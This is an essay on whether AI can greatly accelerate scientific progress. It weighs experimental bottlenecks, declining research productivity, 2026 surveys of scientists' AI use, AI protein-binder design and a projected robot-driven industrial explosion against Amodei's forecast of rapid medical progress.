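In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor stress that they would expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities kept advancing rapidly. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, despite the obvious harm from the delay. AI can't remove an obstacle like that by improving its own design. They add that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's opinion of their thesis, so even AI's mathematical results in 2026 are weak evidence against it.

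Their account seems to fit hospitals and factories better than research. For example, other mathematicians can use a proof as soon as someone has checked it, without reorganizing anything. Amodei also thinks medicine is unusually good at using what it develops. Drugs take years to get approved, but doctors and patients generally use them afterward.

*AI is not normal technology* objects more generally that gradual effects at first wouldn't imply that AI is like earlier technologies. This is correct, but the gradual period could easily last longer than the five to ten years in Amodei's forecast.

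### What happens when thinking takes no time

The main disagreement is about how much scientists can work out by thinking and simulation, and how much needs experiments, machines and time. Suppose a ten-year project has five rounds, each with a year of thinking followed by a year of experiments. If AI makes the thinking instant, the project still takes five years, so it is only twice as fast. A much smarter AI wouldn't help further if the experiments stayed the same.

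If thinking takes up a share *p* of a project, and AI does it *s* times as fast, then

speedup = 1 ÷ (1 − *p* + *p* ÷ *s*)

Even with instant thinking, a tenfold speedup requires thinking to have taken 90% of the time. Few laboratory projects are like that.

But the experiments don't have to stay the same. AI might choose them so well that we learn as much from two rounds as we used to from five. Or if a single team spent each year running four three-month experiments one after another, four teams could run them at once.

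| Change to the ten-year project | Time needed | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Instant thinking | 5 years | 2 times |
| Instant thinking, two rounds instead of five | 2 years | 5 times |
| Instant thinking, four experiments at once | 15 months | 8 times |
| All three changes | 6 months | 20 times |

A bottleneck that seems to cap the gain at twofold can therefore allow a twentyfold gain. The extra teams cost money, though, and they help only if the four experiments don't depend on each other's results. Choosing better experiments saves both money and time. On some AI research tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 already needs less than half as much computation as the best human experts need. But those experiments take hours on a chip, while a study of mice takes months.

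A country could also run a hundred separate projects at once. If thinking were instant and nothing else changed, each project would still take five years, but the country would then have a hundred results. This is why Amodei is open to a thousand years of progress in biology in five to ten years but very skeptical of a hundred years of progress in one. Some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and some microscopes and animal experiments take more than one attempt to get right.

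Better ideas can also make an experiment smaller. The number of patients a clinical trial needs is roughly proportional to

1 ÷ (size of the drug's effect)<sup>2</sup>

so a drug with three times the effect needs about a ninth as many patients. Amodei blames much of the slowness of trials on drugs that barely work, and notes that regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months. However, a trial that has to detect a rare side effect needs many patients no matter how well the drug works.

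### Ideas are getting harder to find

Even without physical bottlenecks, research needs more and more effort to keep up the same pace. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb published the best-known evidence for this in 2020. They defined research productivity as the growth that research produces divided by the effective number of researchers. They found that keeping up the usual doubling in the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, research productivity had halved about every 13 years.

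Fields differ a lot in how much research it takes to cut costs. *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025) uses the same economists' figures to compare how many times total research has to double before costs halve: about 0.2 times for computer chips, 3 times for the whole economy, and between 2 and 10 times for various kinds of farming. Ten doublings means about a thousand times as much research as people have done so far.

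These findings make Amodei's tenfold speedup harder to get than it sounds. If research productivity halves every 13 years, then steady progress requires the total amount of research ever done to double about every 13 years. An ordinary year adds roughly 5.5% to the total. Assuming that this relationship continues,

years' worth of progress = 13 × log<sub>2</sub>(total research at the end ÷ total at the start)

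Ten times the usual effort for ten years makes the total 6.5 times as large, which gives about 35 years' worth of progress rather than 100. Getting 50 years' worth in a decade would take about 24 times the usual effort, and getting 100 would take about 375 times.

Millions of fast AIs might do that much thinking, but they couldn't easily run 375 times as many experiments. The calculation also treats all research as alike, and Amodei would object that a few brilliant people make most of the important discoveries. If he is right, counting researchers understates what a country of geniuses could do. Biology may also differ from the economy as a whole. But anyone who expects ten times as much research to bring ten times the progress has to explain why the pattern of the last century would stop.

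### What scientists reported in 2026

By September 2026, there was some evidence about where AI was saving time. Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, studied 15 million conversations with Google's Gemini and more than 2,600 specialized AI models, and surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK. The scientists said that AI saved them an average of nearly seven hours a week, most of which they spent on more research. Saving seven hours in a 40-hour week lets a person do about 1.2 times as much.

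Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* reports that about 44% of the scientists said their main bottleneck had moved in the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection. The backlog of untested hypotheses had grown for 41% and shrunk for about a quarter.

This is what we would expect from the bottleneck argument. If a lab that can test ten ideas a month goes from having ten to having twelve, its backlog grows by two a month and its experiments go no faster. A backlog can still be useful if AI is good at picking which ideas to test, because the lab can try the best ten out of a hundred. But Codreanu and colleagues also found a shift toward safer questions, which may be less likely to lead to breakthroughs like CRISPR.

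Codreanu told Hall that among scientists who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of that time checking the AI's output, and 46% spend more than a quarter. The researchers recruited the scientists through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented, and people aren't always good judges of how much time a tool saves them.

Automated laboratories could relieve the bottleneck. But James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford who has built virtual labs, told Hall that physical ones can still do only a limited range of experiments, mostly in chemistry. Work with animals is much harder to automate. Automated labs can also be extremely expensive.

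Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions. In its scenarios, as reported by Radar Digital, AI that did all the non-physical work would multiply scientific output by 15 or 16 in fields such as computing and mathematics, and by three or four in biology, chemistry and materials science. Researchers in those laboratory sciences spend about 40% of their time on physical work. If that work took as long as before and the rest took no time, their output would rise by a factor of only 2.5, so Anthropic's model presumably allows for further gains, perhaps because money saved on non-physical work can pay for more lab work.

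If everyone uses the AI available in 2026, the model gives 2.02 times the output in statistics, 1.96 in computing and 1.41 in chemistry. These estimates of what could happen don't fully account for the cost of equipment or the quality of hypotheses. Scientists weren't using Claude much for the work they considered most important to discovery. Coming up with ideas and hypotheses made up 4.2% of scientific sessions in Claude and 2.1% in Claude Code.

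Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), researchers at OpenAI, found a similar pattern in *Science at the Frontier*. Among the 1,819 academic scientists they studied, reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages to ChatGPT about science. When they asked whether AI would speed up discovery in the scientists' own fields, 98% said yes, but only 250 people answered, and they were imagining a discovery that would take ten years without AI (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Survey Finds 97.6% of Respondents Expect AI to Speed Discovery*, 2026). Their answers are good evidence that scientists who use ChatGPT are optimistic, but not that AI is speeding up science.

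### A result from the lab

Some of AI's work in 2026 was tested in the lab. A *protein binder* is a protein that sticks to a chosen target, such as part of a virus, and designing one is an early step toward some drugs. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry*, published in August, reports that two Claude models designed binders from scratch for 15 targets and succeeded on 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked. A specialist has typically needed weeks or months per target.

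A high success rate means fewer experiments. If each design independently has a 22% chance of working, a lab that tests ten has a 92% chance of finding at least one that binds. With a success rate of 1%, it would have to test about 230 for roughly the same chance. Real designs for one target aren't independent, since they can all fail if the target is difficult, but a high success rate still greatly reduces the number of tests needed.

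This is good evidence for Amodei's claim that thinking can partly replace experiments, but much weaker evidence about how quickly new medicines will arrive. A binder still has to reach the right part of the body, have a useful effect there and be safe, and testing for these takes much longer than testing whether it binds. If designing a binder took two months of a ten-year project, making that step instant would shorten the project by less than 2%.

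### From thinking to factories

If physical work is the bottleneck, AI could speed up science by making that work cheap. Davidson and Hadshar call the result an *industrial explosion*, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect it to begin after the intelligence explosion and to start more slowly, because building a factory takes longer than copying an AI. Their numbers are very uncertain, as are Forethought's estimates of the ceiling.

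At first, AI would direct human workers. It might watch them through cameras, advise them as they work, and coordinate whole industries. Davidson and Hadshar guess that better individual work could double physical output, better organization could triple it, and office workers moving into manual jobs could double it again. Multiplied together, these gains would raise output 12-fold, which they round down to 10. They admit that having AI direct workers might reduce people's freedom.

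Robots would then replace the human workers. In 2022, US manufacturers produced value equal to about half of what their buildings and equipment were worth, so investing all of it in more buildings and equipment would have doubled them in about two years. Davidson and Hadshar think AI management could shorten this by a factor of two to four. They estimate that the first doubling of the number of robots would take roughly a year, compared with six years for the most recent doubling worldwide.

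Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper as factories made more of them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. Take three as an example. The first three doublings take a year each, the next three take six months each, and so on. Thirty doublings then take

3 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … + 1/512) ≈ 6 years

Thirty doublings would turn about 100,000 humanoid robots into 100 trillion. That is roughly the number that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power. Without any improvement, at one doubling a year, this growth would take 30 years.

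By the end of this calculation, the number of robots doubles in less than a day. Davidson and Hadshar prefer to assume that doublings could eventually take days or weeks, because fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Even if doublings never get faster than six weeks, the total rises only from six years to about eight, because the slow early doublings take most of the time. The estimate depends much more on whether the first doubling takes one year, and on whether mines, power stations and other equipment improve as quickly as robots. Davidson and Hadshar name the second as a big uncertainty.

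Davidson and Hadshar place nanotechnology last, because small machines can copy themselves faster than large ones once somebody knows how to make them. In Yudkowsky's scenario, the AI goes directly to nanotechnology, starting with a few proteins ordered by mail. Davidson and Hadshar allow that AI might develop nanotechnology before any robot boom, but their main account doesn't rely on that happening. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss why the case for self-reinforcing growth is stronger in physical industry than in software, and how natural resources could limit that growth.

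Robots matter to science mainly because they could build and staff laboratories. In the ten-year project, running four experiments at once took four teams, and an economy with cheap robots could afford hundreds. But more teams wouldn't shorten experiments that have to wait for mice to age. Narayanan and Kapoor would also expect permits, property rights and public opposition to slow construction, and Davidson and Hadshar agree that people may choose not to go that far.

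### Geniuses or ordinary workers

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's economic value will come from automating ordinary work across the economy, rather than from AI doing research. Research is a small part of the economy, and a lot of growth comes from giving workers more and better equipment. Researchers also do much more than reason, so AI that could take over all their work could probably take over most other jobs too.

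Broad automation could raise output much faster than better research would, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose new ideas add one percentage point a year to economic growth, and AI makes research three times as productive. Growth rises by two points, and after 35 years the economy is about twice as large as it would have been. Now suppose instead that AI takes over half of all work at little cost, and people move to the other half over a few years. Output doubles by the time they have moved.

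The comparison favors Erdil and Barnett less when the goal isn't economic output. Automating every office in the world wouldn't prevent Alzheimer's disease, and a cheap drug that did might add little to measured output. Someone who agrees with them about growth can therefore still expect most of the medical progress Amodei describes to come from research. AI has also become excellent at proving theorems before it can do most ordinary jobs, so research advances and broad automation may not arrive in the order they expect. But proving theorems doesn't require a laboratory, whereas in biology AI systems would probably have to wait for ordinary workers, human or robotic, to run the experiments.
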